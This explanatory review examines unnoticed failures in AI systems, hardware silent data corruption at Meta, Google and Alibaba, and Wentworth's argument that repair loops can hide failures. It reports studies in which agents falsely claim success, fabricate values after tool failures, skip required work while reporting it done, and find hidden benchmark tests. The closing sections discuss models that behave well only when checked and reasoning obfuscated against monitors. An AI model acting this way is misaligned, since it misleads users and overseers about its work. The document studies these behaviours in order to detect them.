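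Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, and they recommend that developers base their monitoring of AI products on this classification. They have an interest in showing that ordinary monitoring misses most failures, but they have published their data and code, so others can check the labels.

### Whether better models would fail in the same way

The conversations in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models. In the first version of their paper, Potts and Sudhof argued that the findings would last because many failures arose from how the model handled the conversation, not from a lack of ability. In one case, a teacher asked for 75-word directions for leading the first meeting of a group of colleagues. The model wrote generic directions that were too long, and never asked which subject or age group the teachers taught. It already had enough information about such meetings,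 so more would not have helped. Potts and Sudhof estimated that 94% of failures of this kind would persist with a more capable model.

This figure came from a judgment about old conversations, not from testing a better model. It also rests on the assumption that habits such as answering without asking are fixed, although developers can train models to ask. For the later version, the researchers tested newer models by having GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give new answers in 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%.

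Interactional problems also became less common. In Sonnet 4.6's answers, the share marked as missing a needed clarifying question fell from 39.5% to 21.7%, and the share with an unstated assumption fell from 15.8% to 10.0%, but the share that gave more than the user wanted rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. These marks do not measure quite the same thing as the 94% estimate, but they make it look much too high.

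The improvement may be smaller than it appears. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 could reliably recognise failures in WildChat because it was far more capable than the models it was judging. It had no such advantage over the newer models, one of which was Opus 4.6 itself. Zhou and colleagues found that judges have more trouble detecting the errors of stronger models, so Opus 4.6 may have missed some of the newer models' failures.

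The later version also reports that most of the remaining failures were invisible. This was almost guaranteed, because no user was there to read the new answers and object.

### Skilled users complain more

The number of visible failures depends on who is using the system. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined conversations from an extended version of WildChat that runs to mid-2025. An AI model rated each user's skill from how they worked with the chatbot.

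| Users' skill | Conversations with a failure | Failures that were invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 24% | 85.6% |
| Highest | 64% | 22.1% |

These figures imply that about 21% of the least skilled users' conversations contained only invisible failures, compared with 14% for the most skilled. The skilled users had more failures overall, partly because they attempted harder tasks. A developer who counted complaints would conclude that the product worked worst for skilled users, and might overlook the people who left with a bad answer without complaining.

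However, the relationship is partly circular. The model rated users higher for questioning and refining answers, and lower for accepting them passively. A user who objected to a mistake was therefore more likely to count as skilled, and the objection also made the mistake count as visible. The study cannot show that teaching people to use chatbots would make them notice more errors.

The researchers also excluded 4,335 conversations based on a single prompt for generating images that went viral in 2023. These made up about a quarter of their sample from before October 2024, and the prompt seems to have often produced poor results. The original study covered the same period and probably contains many of these conversations, so its figures partly reflect a short-lived trend.

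*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and recorded a breakdown only when the developer pushed back, so it did not count failures that drew no objection. The rate of breakdowns fell over time, but agents' inaccurate reports of their own work made up a growing share of them. The decline could mean that the agents made fewer mistakes or that their mistakes had become harder to notice.

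### Eight weeks with one agent system

Someone who reads a system's output every day is better placed to notice a failure than a stranger who asks one question. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records the failures of a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes and sending digests to its owner's phone. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 other checks.

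Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automatic indicators showed no problem. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. About 70% were discovered when a person read the output and saw something odd, such as a shallow digest or a missing report.

In one incident, a language model turned a technical error into false news. A malformed character in some text from the web cut short a request to a model, and the server replied with an error message. A logging function wrote that message into the channel that carried the job's results, so the system stored it as a finding. Another model, looking for themes in the findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The owner received it as a routine digest. Sending error messages to a separate channel fixed the problem.

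*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports controlled tests of similar behaviour. When a tool failed, agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. They did this mainly when nothing in the tool's response showed that it had failed. Adding one sentence to the prompt about how to report a failed tool reduced such answers roughly tenfold.

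Only four of Wu's 22 incidents involved fabricated content, and an ordinary script had produced it in one of those. Most of the others were familiar software faults. One job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. In the 60-day failure, the operating system had blocked a backup. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that looked normal.

The tests caught almost none of the 22 incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are ineffective. As Wu points out, faults that the tests caught never became silent incidents, so the collection excludes them. The same selection affects Wu's review of the first 15 incidents, which found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system and write the paper, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Wu also warns that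 the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a program meant to automate some of the user's attention by checking the assistant's output for signs of earlier fabrications. In a test, it caught all six known examples and raised no false alarms on four sound outputs, but it missed all four examples of new kinds. Of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then, 16 had left no text that such a program could read.

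The program raised no alarms in 12 days of live use. Wu did not report this as perfect precision, because precision cannot be calculated without alarms. The system may have produced no fabrications in that time, or it may have produced some that neither the program nor the owner recognised. The program also failed silently ten times during its development. On its first day of full operation, for example, its reports listed its verdicts as affecting the system's quality scores when they did not.

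### What collections of known incidents leave out

Bajaj collected 36 incidents at many organisations from court documents, regulators, company reports, academic papers and the press. Bajaj classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and the incident came to light through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

This differs from Potts and Sudhof's definition, under which a failure is visible if someone complains. One of Bajaj's examples is an Air Canada chatbot that told a bereaved passenger he could apply for a discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. No alert fired, but the passenger objected and won his case at a tribunal. The 53% and 78% figures therefore measure different things, so their rough similarity does not make either more credible.

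Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of evaluation systems, a category that Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that category, 14 of the remaining 31 incidents (45%) were silent. A second engineer checked the classification of 20 incidents and agreed on all of them, but the check covered only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which dates from 1999 and is not a language model. Bajaj's reference list gives the wrong authors and title for Wu's June paper, which is another reason to check the details.

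Even a larger and more careful collection could include only incidents that somebody has discovered. Wu makes the same point about the 22 incidents. Any failure still unnoticed when the study ended is missing, and those that go unnoticed longest are the most likely to be missing. The assistant had been running for only about three months, so a failure that takes a year to notice could not have appeared.

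Publicity also affects which failures are recorded. Bajaj notes that court cases and regulatory filings favour severe incidents. A failure that sets off an alarm and takes ten minutes to repair seldom reaches a court, whereas a silent one may do harm for months and become news. Collections of incidents may therefore omit many loud failures, which would overstate the share that are silent, as well as many silent ones, which would understate it.

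The table shows what the true share of silent failures would be if Bajaj's 19 silent and 17 other incidents were samples of all failures, but the two kinds were not equally likely to become public.

| How often silent failures become public, compared with others | True silent share |
|---|---|
| One tenth as often | 92% |
| Half as often | 69% |
| Equally often | 53% |
| Ten times as often | 10% |

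The collection doesn't show which row is closest to the truth. Adding more incidents from the same sources would make the 53% a more precise description of published cases, but would not correct for failures that nobody reported. Such collections are still useful for learning how failures happen and what eventually exposes them. Estimating how many failures go unnoticed requires examining work that nobody has complained about.

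### Checking agents' claims against a record

Researchers can check an agent's account of a task when the task leaves an independent record. If an agent says it has issued a refund, for example, the shop's database shows whether it did. The studies from 2026 that apply such checks mostly use test tasks instead of work for real customers, so their results can show how agents report their failures, but not how often deployed agents fail.

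*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 test runs in which agents from eight model families handled customer-service requests. The agents failed 1,730 times. They claimed success at the end of 45% of their failed airline tasks and 47% of their failed retail tasks. If they also claimed success whenever they had succeeded, about 11–12% of their success claims were false. A customer told that a booking or refund had gone through would have had no immediate reason to complain.

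In telecom tasks, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in these tasks could also check the state of the system, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. This suggests that independent checking helps, but Advani had only one such setting, and telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

AI judges were poor at finding the false claims. Given one false claim of success and one true one, the best judge would have picked out the false one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple program trained on the wording of earlier runs reached 83% on new tasks. The AI judges gave too much weight to a confident closing message, as did the judges in Sun and colleagues' tests of computer-using agents.

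More capable agents can be less likely to admit failure even when their claims are more reliable overall. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on the same 361 computer tasks:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 113 | 290 |
| Claims of success | 214 | 331 |
| False claims of success | 118 | 64 |
| Admissions of failure | 142 | 0 |

The weaker agent claimed success in 48% of its failures and the stronger one in 90%. But 55% of the weaker agent's claims of success were false, compared with 19% of the stronger one's. Someone who switched to the stronger agent would get far more finished work but would hear about few of the remaining failures. Since the two agents came from different developers, the difference in how often they admitted failure may have little to do with ability.

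Agents also often claimed success falsely in robot tasks. *RUIBench* (November 2026) found that Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. The agents had often already received images that showed the failure. On 23 of the tasks, a separate AI judge given only the final images the agents had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Telling agents when an individual movement had failed helped only a little, because the task can fail even when every movement succeeds.

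Coding agents can produce programs that pass their tests but have security flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 of these silent failures in 1,030 runs. Agents also sometimes skip required work without saying so. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents that had to review sets of files left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in these runs.

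*SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) came closer to everyday conditions by giving 12 models ordinary tasks that used real online services. If a model sent a search term that a service did not recognise, the service returned a normal-looking response with no results and no error message. The models noticed the problem in 12% of cases. In 41% they told the user that there was nothing to find, and in another 12% they invented a figure. Adding the accepted terms to the service's machine-readable description reduced the failures from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89.

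Requiring agents to check their own work can also help if they have something to measure. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) used independent tests to check the finished designs of agents that operate design software. When agents worked in a single step, 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%) were silent failures. When agents had to measure the design before claiming it was finished, silent failures fell to 5 of 156 (3.2%), and the success rate rose from 64.1% to 77.6%.

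## Silent data corruption in computers, and how far the comparison holds

Checking an agent's claims against a database or a measurement works only if the computer doing the checking calculates correctly. Occasionally, a defective processor makes a mistake and records no error. It might multiply 2 by 3 and get 5, and the program would continue with the wrong result. Engineers call this silent data corruption. As with a false pass, nobody has a reason to investigate until the wrong result causes trouble elsewhere. Meta has been looking for such errors since 2018, and Google and Alibaba have published their own findings.

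### Why a defective core raises no error

A modern processor contains several cores, each of which carries out a program's instructions. A weakness in a few of a core's transistors may, for example, make an electrical signal arrive slightly late, so that the core reads a 0 instead of a 1. Most calculations don't depend on that signal and still come out right. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a processor that correctly multiplies 3 by 5 but gets 10 for 3 times 4. A test that included only 3 times 5 would not detect the fault.

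Computers often store extra check bits with data in memory, and a mismatch reveals that the data has changed. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this technique hardly works for calculations. A calculation produces a new value, so a checker has to know the right answer already or work it out again.

Temperature, voltage and age can also determine whether a defective core makes a mistake. In one experiment at Meta, engineers ran the same calculations on a device once a day, and it began to fail after six months. So a processor that passes a test today may fail it later.

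*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem at Google and calls the defective cores "mercurial". The manufacturers' tests had missed the defects. A small change to a program could make its results much more or less reliable, because the defect may lie in a component that only some instructions use.

### How engineers traced missing files to core 59

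*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) describes a case in which a wrong calculation made Facebook lose data. The company stored compressed files and decompressed them on request, spreading the work over many machines. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size and skipped the file if the size was 0. On one machine, this calculation sometimes returned 0 for files that had contents, so the software skipped them and they never reached the database of decompressed files. Other programs then failed to find them, and the system that handled database queries eventually reported a serious loss of data.

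The rule for skipping empty files had worked as intended, but the size it received was wrong. The engineers had only the missing files to start from, and the job didn't always fail. They recorded every step on every machine involved, which led them to a single machine. Its system logs and health monitoring showed nothing unusual.

Next they reduced the job to one that ran on that machine alone. It still failed unpredictably while it ran as several parallel threads. When they restricted it to one thread, the failures became consistent. They occurred on core 59, and only for certain numbers. The software used powers of 1.1, rounded down to whole numbers, and the core got some of them wrong:

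| Calculation, rounded down | Right answer | Core 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1^3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1^−3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1^52 | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1^53 | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1^107 | 26,854 | 32,809 |

The errors that gave a file size of zero were easier to find because they made whole files disappear. An incorrect size of 32,809 looks as plausible as the correct 26,854, and Dixit and colleagues note that errors of this kind could have produced files of the wrong length.

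The engineers still had to find the faulty instruction. They could not step through the program with their usual debugger because the program was written in Scala, which the computer translates into processor instructions as the program runs. Even a simple power involves several operations, since Scala calculates x^y as 2^(y × log₂ x). The engineers printed the translated instructions, which filled 430,000 lines, and cut them to 60 by removing everything that did not affect the error. Running this short program on other machines exposed more defective processors.

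Finding the cause of an error like this can take months. The difficult part was tracing a missing file to a calculation that anyone could repeat. Once the engineers had a program that reproduced the error, they could use ordinary tests to check for the same defect across the company.

### One device in a thousand

Dixit, Boyle and colleagues estimate that about one device in a thousand has a defect of this kind, whereas earlier research assumed about one fault per million devices. The earlier research mostly modelled radiation, such as cosmic rays, which can flip a bit once without damaging the chip. A defective core, by contrast, can make the same mistake repeatedly. Much of the thousandfold difference arises because the older figure excluded manufacturing defects and wear, so the difference doesn't show that chips have become a thousand times less reliable.

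Wang and colleagues tested more than a million Alibaba Cloud processors in 28 data centres over 32 months and found defects in 3.61 per 10,000, or about one in 2,800. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across processor designs and was no lower in newer ones. One in a thousand is therefore a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate overall, but a poor prediction for any particular design.

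These rates measure how many chips are defective, but nobody knows how many wrong results those chips produce, as Dimitris Gizopoulos, a professor of computer architecture, points out in Computer Architecture Today, the blog of the professional group SIGARCH. A defective chip gives a wrong result only when a program uses the faulty part under conditions that trigger the defect. In Alibaba's tests, some combinations of processor and program produced hundreds of errors a minute and others about one every 100 minutes. Two data centres with the same share of defective chips could therefore have very different numbers of wrong results. Gizopoulos thinks the problem needs attention but that some speakers exaggerate it. He also thinks companies can't decide how much protection is worth paying for until somebody estimates the rate of wrong results.

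About 90% of the defective processors that Alibaba found had failed a pre-service test. The rest had passed those tests, and some had also passed several rounds of regular testing. The true share of defective processors that passed the pre-service tests must be higher, because Wang and colleagues know of defects that their tests cannot detect.

Heat explains some of the misses. One processor made errors in a particular test only above 59°C, well within its normal range, and days of testing at lower temperatures found nothing. Another failed a test only if a more demanding test had just heated it up. In a third case, errors became rarer after an update to the test software. The update had not changed the tests, but it made the software run more efficiently, which kept the processor cooler.

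Running many tests also gave less assurance than it might seem to. In one group of tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never found an error. Wang and colleagues suggest giving more time to the tests that have found defects before. This should catch more defects of known kinds but leave less time to discover new kinds, so they recommend running every test in full before a processor enters service.

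Many wrong results are too close to the right ones to look suspicious. When the defective processors miscalculated double-precision numbers, a format that can hold fractions to about 16 digits, the result was off by less than 0.02% in 99.9% of cases. Errors in whole numbers tended to be larger, and in one common format 40% of them were larger than the right answer. A defect can also affect the check instead of the data. One Alibaba processor miscalculated the checksums that a storage program used to detect damage, so the program kept reporting damage where there was none.

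### What Meta's two screening methods missed

Since defective processors can pass every test before entering service, Meta also tests them afterwards. Its tool Fleetscanner tests machines that are already out of service for maintenance, such as a repair or a software upgrade. These tests can run for minutes and use all of a machine's capacity. A second tool, Ripple, runs very short tests alongside a machine's normal work. Dixit and colleagues compared what the two tools had found in about three years:

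| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a test | Minutes | Up to hundreds of milliseconds |
| Share of detected defects it found | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this tool found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | About 15 days |

Fleetscanner found more defects, perhaps because it could run longer and more demanding tests. But some defects caused errors only when a processor switched frequently between test instructions and ordinary work. A long, uninterrupted test could not detect these defects, no matter how often Meta repeated it.

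Ripple's speed partly makes up for its lower coverage. A defective processor that Fleetscanner finds after six months may have been corrupting data all that time, while Ripple might have found it in two weeks. Which tool prevents more harm depends on how often each defect causes errors, and the comparison doesn't measure that.

The percentages cover one family of processor defects, and Dixit and colleagues say that the split differs for others. The figures also exclude defects that both tools missed, although the overlap between two detectors can help researchers estimate how many there are.

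Meta reported in July 2025 that Fleetscanner now covered all its machines every 45 to 60 days, and that Ripple covered them within days. It had also added a third method, Hardware Sentinel, which looks for cores on which ordinary programs run into errors in unusual patterns, without running any tests. Meta says it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%, but does not specify the measure. It can examine far more varied work than any set of tests, but presumably misses defects that never make a program raise an error.

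### Faulty chips in AI training

Training a large AI model is especially vulnerable to silent corruption, because thousands of chips work together for weeks and each step builds on the one before. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Meta used up to 16,000 chips to train Llama 3. If one in a thousand were defective and nobody had screened them, about 16 would be faulty. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks.

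Some of these errors are obvious. A miscalculation can produce "not a number", a marker for an invalid result, which spreads through later calculations and can stop the job. Meta describes a less visible kind, in which the wrong value looks ordinary and the chip passes it to all the others. Training then seems to progress, but the model doesn't improve, and the effects can take weeks or months to appear. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a warning from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that one corrupted value can contaminate the update that every chip receives.

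*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on healthy machines with models trained on defective machines that a cloud company had taken out of service. Most errors in individual calculations were small. Even so, some models trained on the defective machines ended up with different weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and some runs had sudden spikes in the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Different weights don't necessarily make a model worse.

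The loss, which developers usually watch for signs of trouble, can be a poor guide to lasting damage. Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted different parts of the calculation in two small language models. Errors in most parts made the loss jump at once, but the effect faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys, the values that determine which earlier words a model draws on, caused only a modest jump but left the largest difference at the end. A developer who investigated only large jumps would have missed the more harmful errors.

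These experiments used models of about 130 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and corrupted 100,000 values at a time. The researchers also measured damage against the very small differences between normal runs, so an effect could be clear without being large. But *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites separate research in which permanent faults altered a model's weights without any visible change in the loss. Counts of reported incidents would not include such cases.

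Xia and colleagues protect the queries and keys by calculating them twice and comparing the results. Together with their other safeguards, this slowed training by 2–7%. Calculating twice works for temporary faults, which are unlikely to cause the same error twice. It would not have caught the fault in core 59, which gave the same wrong answer every time.

Detecting a permanent defect requires a second device. In the method that Meta described in 2025, other machines repeat randomly chosen training steps, and training stops if the results differ. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (October 2026) describes a newer method that Meta uses on AMD chips. The software replays a training step and compares checksums. If they differ, it has all the chips in the machine do the same work, identifies the chip whose result differs from all the others, and removes the machine from service. Meta runs the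 same check before a machine starts training, and it catches more than twice as many cases as the manufacturer's own tool.

### A bug behind healthy training curves

Repeating a calculation on another machine does not catch a software bug, because both machines run the same code. The training bug that Bajaj uses as an example of structural blindness was a software bug in TRL, a library from the company Hugging Face that many researchers use for reinforcement learning.

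During such training, a penalty can discourage the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. In the method Bajaj describes, the software corrects each token's penalty by multiplying it by a ratio that compares how likely the current and earlier versions are to produce that token. Under one setting, TRL instead multiplied every token's penalty by the average ratio for the whole answer.

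Suppose an answer has two tokens with penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 and ratios of 0.5 and 1.5. The corrected penalty should be

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.80

Using the average ratio of 1 gives a penalty of 0.60, which is too small. If the two ratios were swapped, the correct penalty would be 0.40, so 0.60 would be too large. In both cases the software produces an ordinary-looking number, and training continues.

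According to Bajaj, the loss fell and the reward rose as expected in affected runs. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with the formula that the AI company DeepSeek published. Bajaj concludes that the bug corrupted every run that used this setting before the fix.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* suggests that the bug affected fewer people. It gives this setting as part of a recipe for a training method called GSPO, but the recipe sets the penalty to zero, so multiplying it by the wrong ratio changes nothing. The bug could affect only people who used the setting together with a penalty and its correction. Bajaj does not know how many did, and does not compare models trained before and after the repair. The case shows how a training error can fail to show up in the usual curves, but it is weak evidence of harm.

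### When an AI model corrupts a document

An AI model can corrupt data on a healthy machine with correct software. Laban, Schnabel and Neville studied this at Microsoft in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), using the DELEGATE-52 benchmark. It contains 310 sets of editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The documents are real, and the model also receives related files that it doesn't need.

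Most of these edits have no answer key, so the researchers paired each one with its reverse. In one task, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it then merges them back into one file in date order. If it does both correctly, the result matches the original. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row (20 edits) and measured how much of the original content remained after each round trip.

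A program for each field compares the content instead of the exact wording. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not change the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score considerably. A perfect copy scores 100%.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
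| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The first three were the best of the 19 models tested, and they lost an average of about 25% of the score after 20 edits. All 19 models together lost an average of 50%. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the models preserved almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, kept at least 98% of the score in only 11 of the 52 fields.

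About 80% of the damage came from round trips that lost at least 10 points at once, while many others were nearly perfect. With Opus 4.6, 14% of the sequences had a loss that large in the first round trip and 50% had one by the end, so about 42% of the sequences without one in the first round trip had one later. Someone who found the first few edits sound would have had too much confidence in the rest.

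The damage from stronger models was also harder to notice. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user might notice from the length of the file, while the best models mostly changed content without removing it.

An AI judge would have been a poor substitute for the specialised programs. When GPT-5.4 compared documents, its scores accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. Access to tools for editing files and running code lowered the final scores of the four models tested by an average of about 6 points, though the set-up was simple.

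The method has limits. A failed round trip does not show which of the two edits went wrong, and few users ask a model to undo its work ten times. A model that made no edits would get a perfect score, although the researchers checked that the models attempted the tasks. The method also works only for reversible edits, which excludes tasks such as writing a summary.

In its later *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says that the benchmark doesn't measure whether users were satisfied or got their work done. Products can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. For strong models, Microsoft gives a loss of 19–34% over 20 edits, and less than 1% on average for Python. The wider range is consistent with the original results because it matches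 the five best models instead of the best three. Microsoft sells AI tools for office work, so it has an interest in separating these results from its products. Still, the distinction is fair, since the researchers tested models, not finished products, in a deliberately demanding routine.

The newest models in the study date from early 2026. GPT-5.4 was released 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the table and scored almost five times as high. If progress has continued, the leading models of late 2026 probably do less damage.

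### Where the comparison breaks down

Manufacturers and data centres discard chips that fail tests, so the defective chips still in use are those whose defects the tests missed. This selection removes chips but does not make the missed defects more common. In reinforcement learning, a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts becomes more likely in future, so a model's failures can shift towards those that pass. A test used to train a model may therefore become less informative as training continues, while a hardware test stays about as good at catching a given defect under the same conditions.

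The second difference is that a second device usually provides a much more independent check than a second AI model. If one device in a thousand is defective, another chosen at random has only about a 0.1% chance of being defective too, and an error would go unnoticed only if both made the same mistake on the same calculation. This protection may be weaker for processors of the same design or batch, which Wang and colleagues suspect can be vulnerable in the same way. By contrast, Iyengar's AI judges often accepted the same wrong answers. Models can share errors because they were trained on similar text or because the same features of an answer lead them to accept it.

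The outputs of AI models are also harder to compare. Two healthy processors that carry out the same operations in the same order should produce the same result, so any difference needs investigating. Two models can both answer a question correctly in different words, or make different but equally good changes to a program. A person or an AI judge then has to decide whether the differences matter, and that judgment can also be wrong. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing edits whose combined effect should be no change.

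### Where it still holds

In both cases, other systems treat the wrong result as correct and build on it. Facebook's software left out a file because of one wrong size, and nobody noticed until the symptom appeared in a different program. Wu's assistant stored an error message as a finding, which another model turned into false news. The more systems a wrong result passes through, the harder it is to find its source. Checking results close to where a system produces them therefore makes sense for AI models as well as processors.

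The absence of an alarm is equally poor evidence that a computer or an AI system is working correctly. The machine with the faulty core had clean logs, and the agents that falsely claimed success gave their users no immediate reason to complain. Developers have to look for such failures, as Meta does with Fleetscanner and Ripple. They could test AI systems similarly by mixing tasks with known answers into ordinary work. For instance, a shop could give its agent a few invented refund requests and check its database afterwards.

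Meta's results are a reason to do this during normal operation as well as in a separate test, since Ripple found defects that appeared only when a processor was switching between tests and real work. An AI system may also behave differently in a test because the instructions, files or users differ from those it normally meets. Unlike a processor, a capable model can sometimes recognise a test, so the invented requests would have to look like real ones. A model that had learned to behave well only when it expected a check might still pass them all.

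## Whether finding and fixing errors reaches those the evaluator accepted

Facebook's engineers started looking for a faulty processor only because files had gone missing. Finding and fixing errors always starts with a visible failure like this. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this process therefore leaves hidden failures in place, and that a common way of training AI systems creates more of them.

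Wentworth's main example is a software executive who pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard. The easiest way to earn the bonus is to stop the program from reporting errors. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and the product probably gets worse as undetected problems build up.

Wentworth thinks RLHF works like the executive's bonus, because it rewards a model for outputs in which people see nothing wrong. Wentworth grants that this probably fixes some problems but expects it to make the remaining ones much harder to see. This can happen without anyone intending it, even in a model too weak to plan a deception, because people systematically overlook some kinds of mistake and training on their judgments favours those kinds.

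The essay is about the risk of human extinction from AI. Wentworth expects people to survive the dangers they can observe and work on, and concludes that researchers should concentrate on the others. One objection is that organisations routinely reward employees for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that such problems often become public only after a disaster, and that people in the 20th century lacked the means to wipe out the species. The objection is stronger for ordinary products, because a company can usually survive a failure, learn about it and fix it.

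Developers can't deliberately repair a failure they don't know about. Whether training on approval turns visible failures into hidden ones is an empirical question.

### A better record with the same hidden failures

Suppose a system produces 100 visible and 25 hidden failures per thousand outputs. Each round of repairs halves the number of visible failures but doesn't reduce the number of hidden ones.

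| Rounds of repair | Visible failures | Hidden failures | Hidden share of failures | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 20% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 33% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 25 | 67% | 2.5% |

The measured failure rate falls from 10% to 1.25%, while the true rate falls from 12.5% to 3.75%. The true rate starts at 1.25 times the measured rate and ends at three times it, so the measured rate becomes a worse guide to the true rate as both fall.

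The hidden share of failures, which is the evaluator's miss rate, more than triples here even though the evaluator has not changed, because the repairs removed most of the failures it could catch. Users are better off because there are 70% fewer failures in total and an accepted output is slightly less likely to be wrong. A rising hidden share is therefore not evidence that the repairs did harm.

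The result depends on how the repairs affect hidden failures, and the measured record can't show that effect. The next table gives three possibilities after three rounds of repairs. In the last one, each round hides a fifth of the visible failures it removes instead of fixing them, as Wentworth fears.

| Effect of each round on hidden failures | Visible failures | Hidden failures | Hidden share of failures | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
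|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them too | 12.5 | 3.1 | 20% | 0.3% |
| Leaves them alone | 12.5 | 25 | 67% | 2.5% |
| Adds a fifth of the removed failures | 12.5 | 42.5 | 77% | 4.3% |

The developers would measure a failure rate of 1.25% in all three cases. Even in the last case, total failures fall from 125 to 55. But an accepted output is more likely to be wrong than before the repairs (4.3%, compared with 2.8%), so anyone who relies on the evaluator's approval is worse off.

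### How repairs can still reach hidden failures

Failures that the evaluator missed often surface in other ways. In a discussion of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* by Max Harms (2025), Wentworth accepted this for some fields, saying that market feedback can work if enough customers can recognise the problem. ChatGPT's users recognised the flattery in the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI then withdrew. Customers are less likely to report a false answer that has convinced them.

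Developers can also debug the evaluator. Harms asks whether careful developers could use the repair loop to make an AI "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction from the people in charge of it. Harms compares these developers to a teacher who rewards students for right answers in algebra. A student might cheat, or learn a few tricks that work only on easy questions. But the teacher can search for hidden devices, set harder questions, leave the room, and ask for an essay on the principles. Each test the student passes gives the teacher more evidence that the student understands algebra, but no number of tests can prove it.

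Wentworth answers that people who substitute an easier measurement for a hard one are usually wrong about what they are measuring, and would often do better to ignore the result. Harms is also pessimistic, putting the chance of success at about 11%. They disagree mainly about whether failure is certain.

Wentworth's answer seems too pessimistic for programs and factual questions, where developers can compare an evaluator's verdicts with held-out tests or known answers. It is more persuasive about a model's motives, because nobody has known answers to compare those verdicts with. Debugging an evaluator can also produce another false pass, as happened when an agent still found the hidden test in a repaired benchmark task.

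Developers can also keep some evaluators out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) rejects Wentworth's view that RLHF is uniquely bad, arguing that training on judgments of outputs has helped make current models mostly helpful and honest. But it accepts that a detector used in training is a poor test of the finished model, and recommends reserving some for testing. Training against a detector can remove the signs of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that a model's written reasoning can come to look safe even when the detector sees only its final outputs.

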